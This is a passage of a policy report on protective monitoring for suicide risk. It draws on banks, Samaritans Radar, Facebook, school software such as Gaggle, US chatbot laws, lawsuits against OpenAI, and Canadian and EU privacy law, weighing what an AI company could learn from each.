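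Banks use warnings and delays to protect customers whom a fraudster has persuaded to send money. The bank checks payments for signs of a scam, such as a large transfer to a new recipient, and may ask questions or hold the money. Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. A hold is more coercive than a note on the customer's file, because the bank makes a decision that would otherwise be hers. But it intrudes less on her privacy, because the bank is judging a payment and needn't conclude anything lasting about her.

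Delays will probably help, because scams depend on hurry and on the victim not talking to anyone. Warnings are probably weaker because fraudsters coach people to click past them. The effect of the longer delays will be hard to measure from national fraud losses, because banks also had to start reimbursing most victims that same month. Reimbursement gives banks a financial motive to stop doubtful payments. This mostly serves customers too, but it may also lead banks to hold up honest payments.

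Those mistakes can hurt customers. The FCA describes a woman with severe social anxiety whose bank blocked a transfer. The bank refused to deal with her husband or offer any alternative to the telephone, and the long call left her distressed and dreading another. The bank was right to check the payment, but it needed to do so in a way she could manage. When firms suspect fraud or coercion, they may also contact a relative or friend, even if the customer never arranged this. OpenAI takes a more cautious approach with Trusted Contact, which requires the user to choose the person in advance.

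### What goes wrong with notes

A vulnerability marker is a note on a customer's file that can, for example, spare her from explaining a bereavement to five people. It is also the closest thing a bank has to an AI company's stored flag, and it fails in ways that an AI company should expect from its own flags.

Notes go out of date. Someone who has recovered from depression may not want her bank to treat her as fragile three years later, while someone whose health has got worse may still be recorded as fine. In one of the FCA's cases, a man wrote to a debt management firm to say that he had cancer and had stopped working. The firm did nothing and kept collecting payments he couldn't afford until his annual review, six months later. One energy company avoids some of this by agreeing a review date with the customer whenever it records a temporary problem. An AI company could do the same, or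 delete the flag on that date.

Recording what a customer needs, such as "send large print", also reveals less than recording a diagnosis, and it tells staff what to do. Under TEXAS, a common method for debt collectors, staff thank the customer for telling them about her difficulty, explain how the firm will use the information, ask for her consent or check that she doesn't object, and only then ask questions and point her to help. When a firm infers a marker instead, it skips these steps because it hasn't had a conversation with the customer.

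Staff may ignore a note even when it is accurate. In some of the banks that the FCA examined, call handlers didn't look at the information in the system. In another case, a lender knew that an elderly woman was vulnerable and phoned her several times to check that she wanted a loan. She kept changing her mind, but the lender went ahead anyway, so apparently nothing she said on the calls could stop the loan. The lender wrote off the debt after her daughter and a lawyer intervened, by which time she was known to have dementia.

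Customers have reason to fear that a note will lead a bank to refuse them credit. A responsible lender that learns Dana is struggling with four cards probably shouldn't give her a fifth. Refusing may protect her, but it won't feel like help if she was counting on that card to pay the rent, and she could reasonably decide to say nothing. A bank can promise not to use a note about her anxiety against her, but it can't honestly promise to ignore everything it learns about her debts.

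The most dangerous notes concern economic abuse, in which someone controls a partner through money. In the FCA's 2020 survey, one adult in five had lent someone a bank card or shared a PIN or password in the past year. If a victim's partner can open her banking app, a kind message about "your recent disclosure" could tell him that she has asked for help. So could a letter to their home or a careless remark to him on a call about their joint account. There seem to be no figures on how often this happens. The FCA tells firms that staff should know how abusers use financial services and how to help victims safely. For some customers, that will mean keeping the note where only a specialist team can see it.

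Even then, the bank may have little to offer. Gabby's former husband was still named on her mortgage and, out of spite, wouldn't agree to a new fixed rate. Her lender put her through to its financial abuse team, which was sympathetic but said it couldn't help unless she took him to court. She paid more every month until the problem was resolved, though she told Critical Research she valued the sympathy.

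### Whether a bank is different

Many people would probably accept more monitoring from a bank than from an AI assistant. A bank has to record payments in order to make them, and customers expect it to watch for fraud. Its regulator can demand evidence and impose fines. It also owes its customers a duty of confidentiality, which English courts have recognised since the *Tournier* case of 1924. The 20 people whom Critical Research interviewed also seemed to trust banks more than other financial firms.

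Banks and AI companies both already hold records about their customers, so the existence of those records does little to distinguish them. In both cases, the privacy problem starts when the company draws inferences from the records. A customer expects her bank to notice a stolen card, but she may not expect it to infer from her late-night shopping that she is lonely.

Regulation makes more of a difference, but a limited one. The FCA can ask a bank what happened to its vulnerable customers, but when it asked 29 firms about this in 2024, most couldn't show that they monitored it effectively. A bank's duty of confidentiality also has exceptions, including when the law compels disclosure and, in some circumstances, when the bank's own interests require it. Banks earn money from overdrafts and card interest, so the customers they are supposed to protect can be among their more profitable ones.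 And almost everyone needs a bank account, so customers who put up with monitoring may have no alternative.

The bigger difference is what each company can do about the problem. Dana's bank can freeze the interest on her card, agree a lower payment or refer her to a debt charity, which deals with part of what is keeping her awake. If the bank has misread her account, she can point to the payments and correct it. An assistant knows much more about how she feels but can't change her debts. It would have to intrude further to find out that she needs help, and could then do less to help her.

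## What do social media and school monitoring show?

Dana's bank monitors mostly her payments. Social media companies and American schools have spent about a decade monitoring what people write, which is much closer to what an AI company would do. One of the first attempts, by a charity that knew a great deal about suicide, lasted nine days.

### Emails to followers

Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, launched a free tool called Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. People signed up to have it monitor the Twitter accounts they followed. It searched tweets for phrases that might mean someone was struggling to cope, then emailed the follower a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. If a user had tweeted "I can't keep doing this", one of their followers might have received an email about it without the user's knowledge.

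Followers could already see these tweets, and Samaritans only wanted to give friends a second chance to notice them. But TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users* objected that a follower isn't necessarily a friend. A bully could also sign up and find out when his target was at her lowest. Radar added a judgement that she was in trouble to what she had already made public, and sent it to any follower who asked.

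People had little say in whether Samaritans Radar monitored them. Samaritans suggested that they make their tweets private or join a whitelist, according to Privacy International's *Samaritans test online app to identify those in need of help*. To avoid monitoring, they therefore had to withdraw from public conversation or identify themselves to a suicide charity. HuffPost's *Why the Samaritans Were the Worst Possible People to Run Samaritans Radar* reports that Radar scanned almost two million accounts and that more than 1,200 people signed a petition against it. Some of them said that worries about surveillance had put them off seeking support.

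Samaritans had legal advice that the tool was lawful, but suspended it on 7 November, apologised a week later and eventually deleted the data. The evidence behind Radar had also been thin. Samaritans cited a 2013 study that found an association between the rate of at-risk tweets and the suicide rate. That association could exist even if hardly any of the tweets came from people in danger, so it was a poor reason to email someone about a particular tweet.

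### Calls to the emergency services

In November 2017 Facebook announced a system that sent worrying posts to its own staff instead of to followers. Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, explains the steps:

1. Classifiers score a post and the comments under it by how closely they resemble earlier confirmed cases.
2. Another model combines those scores with details such as the time of day and the day of the week.
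3. A trained member of staff reviews the posts that the software flags.
4. If the reviewer thinks the user is at risk, Facebook shows the user helplines and suggests contacting a friend. If the danger seems imminent, it may call the local authorities.

Early versions of the software flagged too many harmless posts to be useful, because people often write things like "I have so much homework I want to kill myself". Engineers improved it by training it on posts that users had reported and reviewers had dismissed. Friends' comments also helped, because "Tell me where you are" tended to appear under the most serious posts and "Call anytime" under less urgent ones. An AI company doesn't have such comments, because a user's friends can't see the chats.

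In *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), the legal scholar Mason Marks identified a weakness in how Facebook trained its suicide prediction model. Facebook didn't know whether the people it flagged went on to attempt suicide, so it relied on substitutes such as users' reports and its reviewers' decisions. A model trained this way learns what reviewers find alarming, including whatever they tend to get wrong. Medical researchers, by contrast, can check a patient's later records to see what happened.

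Ian Barnett, a biostatistician, and John Torous, a psychiatrist, proposed tracking each user's risk over time. Marks replied that Facebook would then have to keep a mental health profile of everyone, and still wouldn't know who had attempted suicide. An AI company that built a long record of Dana's moods would have the same problem.

Facebook did publish how often it called for help. Rosen (2017), in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, gave the first figure, MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) reported a total for the following year, and Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) has the latest. (Meta is Facebook's parent company.)

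| Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Rosen, November 2017 | Over 100 in a month | Checks by first responders after software flagged a post |
| Card, September 2018 | Over 1,000 since launch | The same |
| MPR News, November 2018 | 3,500 in a year | Reports to emergency responders prompted by software |
| Meta, July 2026 | Over 19,000 in 2025 | Referrals to emergency services about posts |

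The last figure is about 52 a day. It may include posts that other users reported, so it doesn't show that the software now finds five times as many people. More importantly, none of the figures shows how many of these people were in danger, or what happened when someone went to check on them.

Some visits went badly. Police made one woman go to hospital for screening although she told them she wasn't having suicidal thoughts, according to a New York Times report summarised by Advisory Board (2019). Petrie-Flom Center (2018) pointed out that outsiders didn't know how often this happened. A hospital stay can keep someone alive in the short term, but suicide risk is high just after discharge, so forcing people to go might do more harm than good.

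Barnett and Torous wanted Facebook to follow the ethical rules for medical research, including outside review and informed consent, according to CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns*. Facebook answered that it was detecting worrying posts, not collecting health data or measuring anyone's overall risk. That distinction is reasonable when Facebook responds to a post with a helpline message, but much less so when it sends police to someone's home.

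Facebook also had defenders. Toomey, in *On Social Suicide Prevention*, called the argument for regulating the system like medicine "misguided and alarmist", and warned against rejecting a useful system because it is imperfect. The case for acting is strongest when someone is broadcasting an attempt live and friends are asking where they are, and even Marks would allow monitoring of live streams. But Facebook could have answered many of its critics by taking a random sample of a few hundred calls and asking police forces how often they found someone in danger and how often they took someone to hospital unwillingly. It doesn't seem to have published anything like this.

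From the start, Facebook excluded the European Union from its suicide-screening tool. Fortune (2017) reported that the company cited "sensitivities" it declined to discuss, while Becker's Hospital Review's *Here’s why Facebook’s suicide-screening tool is used in the US* attributes the exclusion to EU data protection law. Comparing suicide rates inside and outside the EU wouldn't show whether the tool worked, because 3,500 calls a year are far too few to affect national figures.

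### Meta's newer alerts

Meta now alerts parents as well. If a teenager on a supervised Instagram account searches several times in a short period for terms related to suicide or self-harm, Instagram blocks the results, shows helplines and notifies the parent. It doesn't publish how many searches trigger an alert. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) announced the alerts in February, and they reached the EU in May and the rest of the world by August. *Parents can now get Meta alerts about teens’ suicide, self-harm searches* (Broderick, 2026) reports that Meta extended them to Facebook searches in October.

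The word "suicide" alone can count towards an alert, so a pupil researching an essay could trigger one. Meta accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary. Since July it has also alerted parents about chats with its assistant, Meta AI, but staff check each flagged chat first.

Meta is building a way to call emergency services about adults' and teenagers' chats with Meta AI, as well as about posts. OpenAI doesn't appear to call them for adults at risk of suicide. Meta describes its plan as an extension of its work on posts, but many people tell an assistant things precisely because a chat, unlike a post, has no audience.

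### What schools scan

Since the pandemic, nearly every American pupil has had a laptop or tablet from school, and many schools pay a company to monitor what pupils do on it. Schools must also use web filters, which block pages. Monitoring software goes further by linking what a pupil wrote to their name and alerting staff.

O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of the 14 companies they could find that provide online monitoring to schools. Twelve monitor private communications such as emails and documents, eleven monitor browsing, and seven monitor social media. Twelve operate around the clock. Poorer pupils may therefore be monitored more, because a child whose only computer belongs to the school uses it for everything.

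Gaggle, one of the largest school monitoring companies, covers more than 5.8 million students in over 1,500 school districts, according to *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026). An investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, which The Hechinger Report also published in 2025, describes how it works in Vancouver, Washington. Software scans what pupils write and search for on school devices, and on their own devices if they log in to a school account. When it finds a possible sign of suicide, self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers. If they think the matter might be serious, Gaggle alerts the school. In an emergency it phones school officials, and if nobody answers it may ask the police to visit the pupil.

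In one year, monitoring software issued alerts about nearly 2,200 Vancouver pupils, about 10% of the total. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four. One pupil there, Bryn Foster, was flagged for a short story with a mildly violent scene. Novelists have the same problem with chatbot classifiers, so a high rate of alerts at a school full of young writers is unsurprising.

The reporters learned much of this by accident, when they asked what kinds of writing triggered alerts and the district sent them links to almost 3,500 screenshots. The screenshots showed pupils' names and needed no password. Pupils had written about depression, addiction, eating disorders and heartbreak. At least six had written about being gay or transgender, or about struggling with their gender, in documents that school officials could read.

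Gaggle has since made the screenshots viewable only with an account, but the restriction starts 72 hours after the links are created. It says the links have to work without a login until then because school staff often receive them on their phones late at night. That is a good reason, but it means anyone with a link can open the most sensitive files during those 72 hours.

### False alarms and arrests

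The best figures on errors come from Lawrence, Kansas. Public records show that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. Staff also questioned pupils from a photography class about suspected nudity. One of them, Morris, worked out that the flagged picture was a portrait of two girls in tank tops, according to the AI Incident Database. Gaggle had already deleted the photographs from the pupils' school accounts, so those without their own copies couldn't easily show they were innocent.

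A system that is right a third of the time may be acceptable if a mistake leads to a short talk with a kind counsellor. Chele Pierce, a counsellor in Vancouver, welcomes even unnecessary alerts as a chance to meet pupils she doesn't know. But schools don't always respond gently. In Tennessee, where state law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans after friends teased her about her tan. Police arrested her that morning, and her mother says they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said he wished the school had treated it as "a teachable moment".

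That alert was about danger to others, but the same software also looks for suicide risk, and those alerts can lead to force too. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. The district has more than 100,000 pupils, so the alerts counted here were presumably the most serious. Some of those children may well be alive because of the intervention. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer quoted by Lurye, says many children remember such examinations as traumatic, and nobody has published how the children in these 72 cases fared.

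Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence school district in August 2025, alleging that the monitoring violated their rights to free speech and freedom from unreasonable searches. The district meanwhile replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a school board vote, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software*. Student journalists asked for records about the switch and got none. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that the district had broken the state's open records law, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*. In July she ordered the district to pay the students' legal fees. Neither ruling settles whether the monitoring was constitutional.

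### Whether the alerts save lives

Many people who work in schools are convinced that monitoring software protects students. Lawrence officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A Vancouver counsellor, who spoke anonymously, receives three or four alerts a month and said that families often don't know their child is struggling until the school calls. A middle school pupil near Seattle who may have been trafficked deliberately wrote messages for the software to find, knowing a staff member would read them.

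This testimony deserves weight because staff see the child's face when they ask about an alert, and can often tell whether the trouble is real. But they can't know what would have happened without the alert, and they are less likely to hear from a pupil who has stopped writing things down. The same Vancouver counsellor said that pupils "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, 58% of students whose schools monitored them agreed that they didn't share their true thoughts online because of the monitoring.

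Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) says the company helped save 1,088 lives in the 2024–25 school year, during which it made 26,855 emergency calls. The digital rights group EFF objects that Gaggle designed the measure itself. The number also looks too high on a rough check. About 10 in 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 19 die by suicide each year, and the rate is much lower for younger children. Even at the older teenagers' rate, about 600 of Gaggle's roughly 6 million students would die by suicide in a year. Gaggle may be counting everyone who seemed close to an attempt, which would overstate the lives saved because most people survive attempts.

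*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* offers better evidence. Beacon is a similar product that looks for signs of suicide and self-harm. The study compared 65 counties where schools used it steadily with 1,236 control counties. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The difference remained significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

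If monitoring caused even a quarter of that difference, it would be a strong argument in its favour. But Beacon wasn't assigned at random, and districts that bought it may also have hired counsellors or started other prevention programmes. The Beacon study includes a warning that it can't establish much about causes. The effect is also suspiciously large. Some young people in those counties had left school or attended schools without Beacon, so the effect on monitored pupils would have to be even bigger than 26%. REACH VET, in which clinicians contact their own patients, was linked to only 5% fewer suicide attempts.

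In 2023, the research institute RAND found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks from monitoring. Its researchers were more critical in TIME the following year, arguing that monitoring might create more problems than it solves, though K-12 Dive reports that RAND also thought it might help prevent suicide. Districts already know which pupils the software flagged, so they could easily learn more by recording whether each one got help. Vancouver's three-year contract costs $328,036, roughly the price of one extra counsellor, so it would also be worth comparing schools that bought the software with schools that hired a counsellor instead.

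### The people who read the alerts

Companies often cite human review as their safeguard against such mistakes, but only six of the 14 school monitoring companies report having a review team. In 2022 former Gaggle moderators told the education news site The 74 that they were paid about $10 an hour and pressed to work fast, that pupils' data was weakly protected, and that the material traumatised some of them. Facebook's moderators, who review violent and abusive posts as well as suicidal ones, sued over post-traumatic stress, and in 2020 the company agreed to pay $52 million. Barnett and Torous complained that little was known about the credentials of the staff who reviewed suicidal posts, according to The London Economic.

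Review surely removes many errors, but none of these companies seems to publish how many flags its reviewers reject. In the earlier worked example, hypothetical reviewers raised the share of correct alerts to 71%. In Lawrence, little more than a third of alerts were correct, even though Gaggle's process includes review before an alert reaches the school. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because Lawrence's alerts also covered nudity and violence, and the schools themselves decided which alerts were a "nonissue".

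Reviewers with better pay and more time would do better, but they would still see only a screenshot. They would also still have a strong reason to pass it on, because a missed case attracts far more attention than a false alarm. Meta's explicit policy for its chat alerts is to tell the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous. Reviewers working under such a rule remove the obvious mistakes and leave the doubtful cases for someone else to judge.

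### A mistake that nobody would undo

Human reviewers sometimes confirm a system's mistake. In 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom The New York Times called Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen groin at a nurse's request before a video consultation. His phone backed up the photos to Google, whose software flagged them as child sexual abuse material. Google disabled his account and reported him. He lost his email, contacts, phone number and years of family photographs.

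Google scans for such images to protect the children in them, not the account holder, so this isn't protective monitoring. But what happened next is relevant to any system that flags people. The police investigated and found that no crime had occurred. The detective couldn't reach Mark by phone or email because Google had cut off both. Mark sent Google the police report, but it still refused to restore his account. When the Times asked about the case in 2022, Google stood by its decision and said its reviewers hadn't seen a rash or redness in the pictures.

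The detective knew that Mark was innocent but had no power over his account, and the people who did wouldn't change their minds. Dana would be in a weaker position than Mark if an AI company wrongly recorded her as suicidal, because no police report could prove what she had meant. She would need to reach someone who could listen to her explanation and delete the flag.

### Who agrees, and who gets the alert

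The people being monitored in these cases rarely chose it. A follower switched on Radar, Facebook enrolled its users, and school districts sign the contracts for their pupils. Parents don't always know about the monitoring. Zoe's father, Tim Reiland, found out that her district used Gaggle only when he asked if she could bring her own laptop to school, and the district refused. In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher who didn't know the district was trying out Gaggle promised a student confidentiality for an assignment about mental health. The software then reported something private the student had disclosed.

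Adults make many decisions for children, and a school has some right to know what happens on its own computers. Patterson argues that a school will be held liable if it misses a threat. O'Daffer and colleagues cite research in which most parents and teachers support monitoring for risks of harm, while students have mixed views. These reasons are much weaker for Dana, who is 34, and nobody else can agree to monitoring on her behalf.

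The person who receives an alert also has to be able to help. An LGBTQ+ advocate told Durham's school board that one of Gaggle's self-harm alerts had outed a student to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023, although most staff had found it helpful. Even a well-meaning parent may not know what to do. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity set up by the family of a 14-year-old who took her own life, warned that Instagram's alerts would leave parents "panicked and ill-prepared", according to KBC's *Instagram to alert parents if teens search for self-harm and suicide content*. Meta includes expert advice with each alert, but MRI's *Helping Parents Navigate Child Suicide Risk* notes that little research has examined how parents interpret such alerts or what they do next.

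Schools at least employ people whose job is to help, though often too few. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, told the reporters that without enough counsellors, "issuing more alerts is not actually going to improve suicide prevention".

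## What does the law require, and what does it forbid?

Schools and social media companies mostly chose to monitor people for suicide risk, but American states have begun to require AI companies to do so. According to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026), 11 states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that all the laws it surveyed require companies to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. But privacy laws in Europe and in some of the same states restrict what a company may infer about anyone's mental health.

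### Duties to detect

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a company may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The definition covers any system that gives human-like responses, can meet someone's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, so it probably includes some general-purpose assistants. But *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, interprets SB 243 as covering only platforms that offer several chatbots, so the law may not cover an assistant like Dana's.

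New York's slightly older law has been in force since November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The New York duties in the table come from the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), and the Oregon and Washington duties come from Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026).

| Law | In force | What companies must detect | Required response | What they must report or publish |
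|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | Suicidal thoughts, self-harm | Referral to a crisis service | Nothing under this section |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Suicidal thoughts, self-harm | Referral to a crisis service | The protocol and, from July 2027, the yearly number of referrals |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | Suicidal or self-harming thoughts or intent | Referral, then further intervention if the user continues | The protocol and the yearly number of referrals |
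| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | Suicidal thoughts, self-harm, including eating disorders | Referral by software or a person | The protocol and the yearly number of referrals |

None of these four laws requires a company to alert a relative or the police. In California or New York, a company could probably comply by checking each message, showing a helpline when needed, and keeping only a running count. Oregon's law also requires the company to notice when someone is still expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. It doesn't define "additional intervention", so a cautious company might start sending such chats to human reviewers.

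The reports won't show whether the detection works. In the earlier example of a million users, the classifier with 99% specificity would produce about 11,300 referrals and the one with 99.9% specificity about 2,350, although both catch the same 1,350 people at risk. A reader of the reports might think the company using the first classifier was helping nearly five times as many people. Hanson adds that companies will undercount when their models miss indirect expressions of suicidal thoughts. The reports would be more useful if clinicians checked a random sample of conversations and companies published the error rates.

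### Adam's Law

California went further for children in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Companies must either determine every user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Most of the obligations start in July 2027.

If a company determines that a child is at credible and imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked, unless doing so risks serious harm to the child, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies would have to alert parents, but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires only one of the two. A company that notifies a parent must also tell the child.

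The choice also affects how long the company keeps the chats. If it notifies a parent, it must preserve for at least three years the conversations that indicate a risk of self-harm, and may not delete the child's account during that time. The same applies if it knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. Otherwise, a company that only connects the child to a crisis line apparently has no such duty. Legislators presumably wanted families and courts to have the evidence, but the duty also prevents a teenager who uses ChatGPT from having those conversations erased during that time.

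Adam's Law also protects privacy by banning companies from selling children's data or using what a child says in a chat to target adverts, and by requiring them to turn off memory between conversations by default. However, the memory rule exempts information needed for the child's safety, so a company could still keep something like OpenAI's safety summaries.

The law addresses dependence mostly by regulating the chatbot. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop it from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, and the default limit is two hours of chatting a day. Neither rule requires the company to identify dependent children.

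### A bill that went further

Another California bill, AB 1988, would have made human review compulsory. It defined a "credible crisis expression" as a statement that reasonably indicates, in context, an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. A match with a keyword wouldn't have been enough. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) gives the procedure:

1. After the first such statement, the chatbot warns the user and shows crisis services.
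2. After a second within 72 hours, it stops conversing.
3. It stays silent until a member of staff or an agent has read the statement in context and decided what to do.
4. The company documents the decision, which could include suspending the account or notifying the authorities.

An earlier draft would have paused the chat for 20 minutes and required no reviewer. The bill's sponsor, the crisis service Didi Hirsch, argued that chatbots aren't equipped to care for people in crisis, and a pause might lead someone to call a person instead. But if Dana wrote "I can't keep doing this" two nights in a row and the classifier misread her, she would lose her assistant and have a stranger read her chat. If the classifier was right, she would be alone until the stranger reviewed the chat, and the bill set no deadline for that review.

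The Assembly passed AB 1988, but a Senate committee cancelled all three of the bill's June hearings at the request of its author, Gail Pellerin. The legislative session ended at the end of August, and the bill doesn't seem to have become law.

### What counts as evidence

SB 243 requires companies to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, and Oregon's law uses the same phrase for detecting them. Neither law specifies which methods qualify. Hanson points out that methods in which people report their moods several times a day depend on those people continuing to answer, and that researchers don't agree on which signals best predict self-harm.

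The requirement is reasonable if it covers only what a user has expressed, which clinicians can check, as they did in the audit of Ash. It would be nearly impossible to meet if a court read it as requiring companies to predict who will attempt suicide. The word "intent" in Oregon's law supports that reading, because people often don't state their intentions and a company would have to infer them.

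That inference can fall under privacy law. Hanson notes that Washington's My Health My Data Act and Connecticut's privacy law treat an algorithm's conclusion about someone's mental state as protected health data. Washington therefore requires companies to identify suicidal users but restricts the data this produces. A company can probably comply with both Washington laws if it infers only enough to show a helpline and keeps nothing. Complying with both is harder if the company wants to improve its classifier, which takes many real conversations from people in distress. Removing names and dates from those conversations can strip out context the classifier needs, but keeping that context makes the person easier to recognise.

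### What the lawsuits say companies knew

Families began suing before most of these laws existed. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, Adam Raine's parents rely heavily on OpenAI's own monitoring. They allege that its systems flagged 377 messages, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, and that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, when he died. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

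Later suits make similar claims. The Assembly committee's list includes the case of a 26-year-old man in Florida who allegedly told ChatGPT about concrete steps he was taking towards suicide in August 2025. Nobody alerted the authorities. OpenAI's self-harm policy at the time was not to alert them, so a jury might have to decide whether the policy itself was negligent.

In one week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed complaints against OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three of the complaints, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

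There is little case law on these questions. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of a suit against Character.AI over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, and let the family pursue claims that the app was a defective product. The family settled in January 2026, so no jury decided the case. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* describes families who do not yet know whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible, and no court seems to have found OpenAI liable for a user's suicide.

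### Why monitoring can make a company easier to sue

To win a negligence case, a user's family generally has to show that the company owed the user a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm by that failure. Courts often ask whether the company could have foreseen the harm. Monitoring can make this easier to prove, because the family may be able to cite the dated score that the system gave each alarming message. If the company didn't monitor the user's messages, the family has to argue that it should have.

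After the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argued it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. The first argument is much weaker if a company's own software gave a user's plans a score of 90%.

Monitoring can create a legal duty as well as evidence of one. Under a long-standing principle of American law, someone who starts to help another person may be liable for doing it carelessly if the carelessness increases the danger or the person relied on the help. Dana, for example, might have a claim if she chose her sister as a trusted contact, didn't tell her about a bad night because she expected OpenAI to do it, and the alert never went out. Knowing about a danger can also increase the damages, because California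 allows punitive damages against a defendant who consciously disregarded someone's safety.

The family would still have to prove that acting on the flag would have made a difference, which is hard when there is no proof that even REACH VET's outreach prevents suicides. Records can also help a company, for instance by showing that it responded quickly. Ignorance is becoming a poor defence in suicide cases, because a company that never looks for suicide risk would break the state laws. It may still be a good defence in cases of emotional dependence in adults, which none of the four laws in the table requires anyone to measure. A company's lawyers could sensibly advise it to monitor for suicide risk, respond to nearly everything it finds, and avoid finding out who is dependent.

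### Canada's unanswered question

Canadian regulators examined OpenAI's use of personal data while politicians were asking why it hadn't shared more with the police. In May 2026 the federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, and his counterparts in British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec concluded a three-year investigation. paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026) reports that they found OpenAI had collected too much information to train its models, including sensitive details about people's health and political views. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* adds that it hadn't obtained people's consent.

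OpenAI retired the models concerned and promised further changes. It had three months to tell people using ChatGPT without an account that it may use their chats for training and that they shouldn't share sensitive information. This advice is sensible for training but awkward for protective monitoring, which depends on people sharing sensitive information.

The findings concerned how OpenAI built its models, so they don't settle whether it may scan chats for suicide risk. Dufresne called the duty to disclose risks to the authorities "a separate issue" and said Parliament might take it up. Canada's federal privacy law already permits a company to disclose information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company must then inform the person whose information it disclosed, if that person is alive, in writing and without delay. OpenAI could therefore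 probably have reported an emergency lawfully, but this permission doesn't establish when a company must report one.

### Three poor fits in the GDPR

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company that uses health data needs a legal basis, as it would for any personal data. It must also qualify for one of a short list of exceptions to a general ban on using sensitive data.

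An inference can count as health data even if the user never mentioned her health. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that the ban covers information that reveals something sensitive only indirectly. In a 2024 case about online pharmacies, it treated a customer's order as health data even though the medicine might have been for somebody else. The court has also said that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct. A flag that marks Dana as probably suicidal would therefore very likely be health data, even if she was only talking about the loans.

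Consent is the most obvious exception, but it must be explicit, specific and freely given, and the user can withdraw it at any time. It suits a feature people choose, like Trusted Contact, but works badly for background monitoring because the people a company most wants to reach may refuse or never open the settings. Making consent a condition of using the assistant would cast doubt on whether the user gave it freely.

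Even in a suicidal crisis, the exception for vital interests allows the use of health data only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. It would cover someone who is unconscious and might cover someone in the middle of an attempt. It would not cover a woman typing questions about a payday loan, because she can also answer a question about consent. The exception is a much better ground for calling an ambulance than for scanning everyone's chats in case someone needs one.

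The "legitimate interests" basis lets a company use ordinary data without consent if it needs to and the person's interests don't outweigh its own. Protecting users is a reasonable interest to claim. But using health data also requires a separate exception, and none of the available exceptions is similar to legitimate interests. A company might therefore rely on this basis to count Dana's visits, but not to conclude that she is depressed.

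Under the GDPR, a legal obligation is a basis for processing personal data only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so a duty under American law, such as California's, doesn't authorise a scan in Germany.

### Britain's safeguarding grounds

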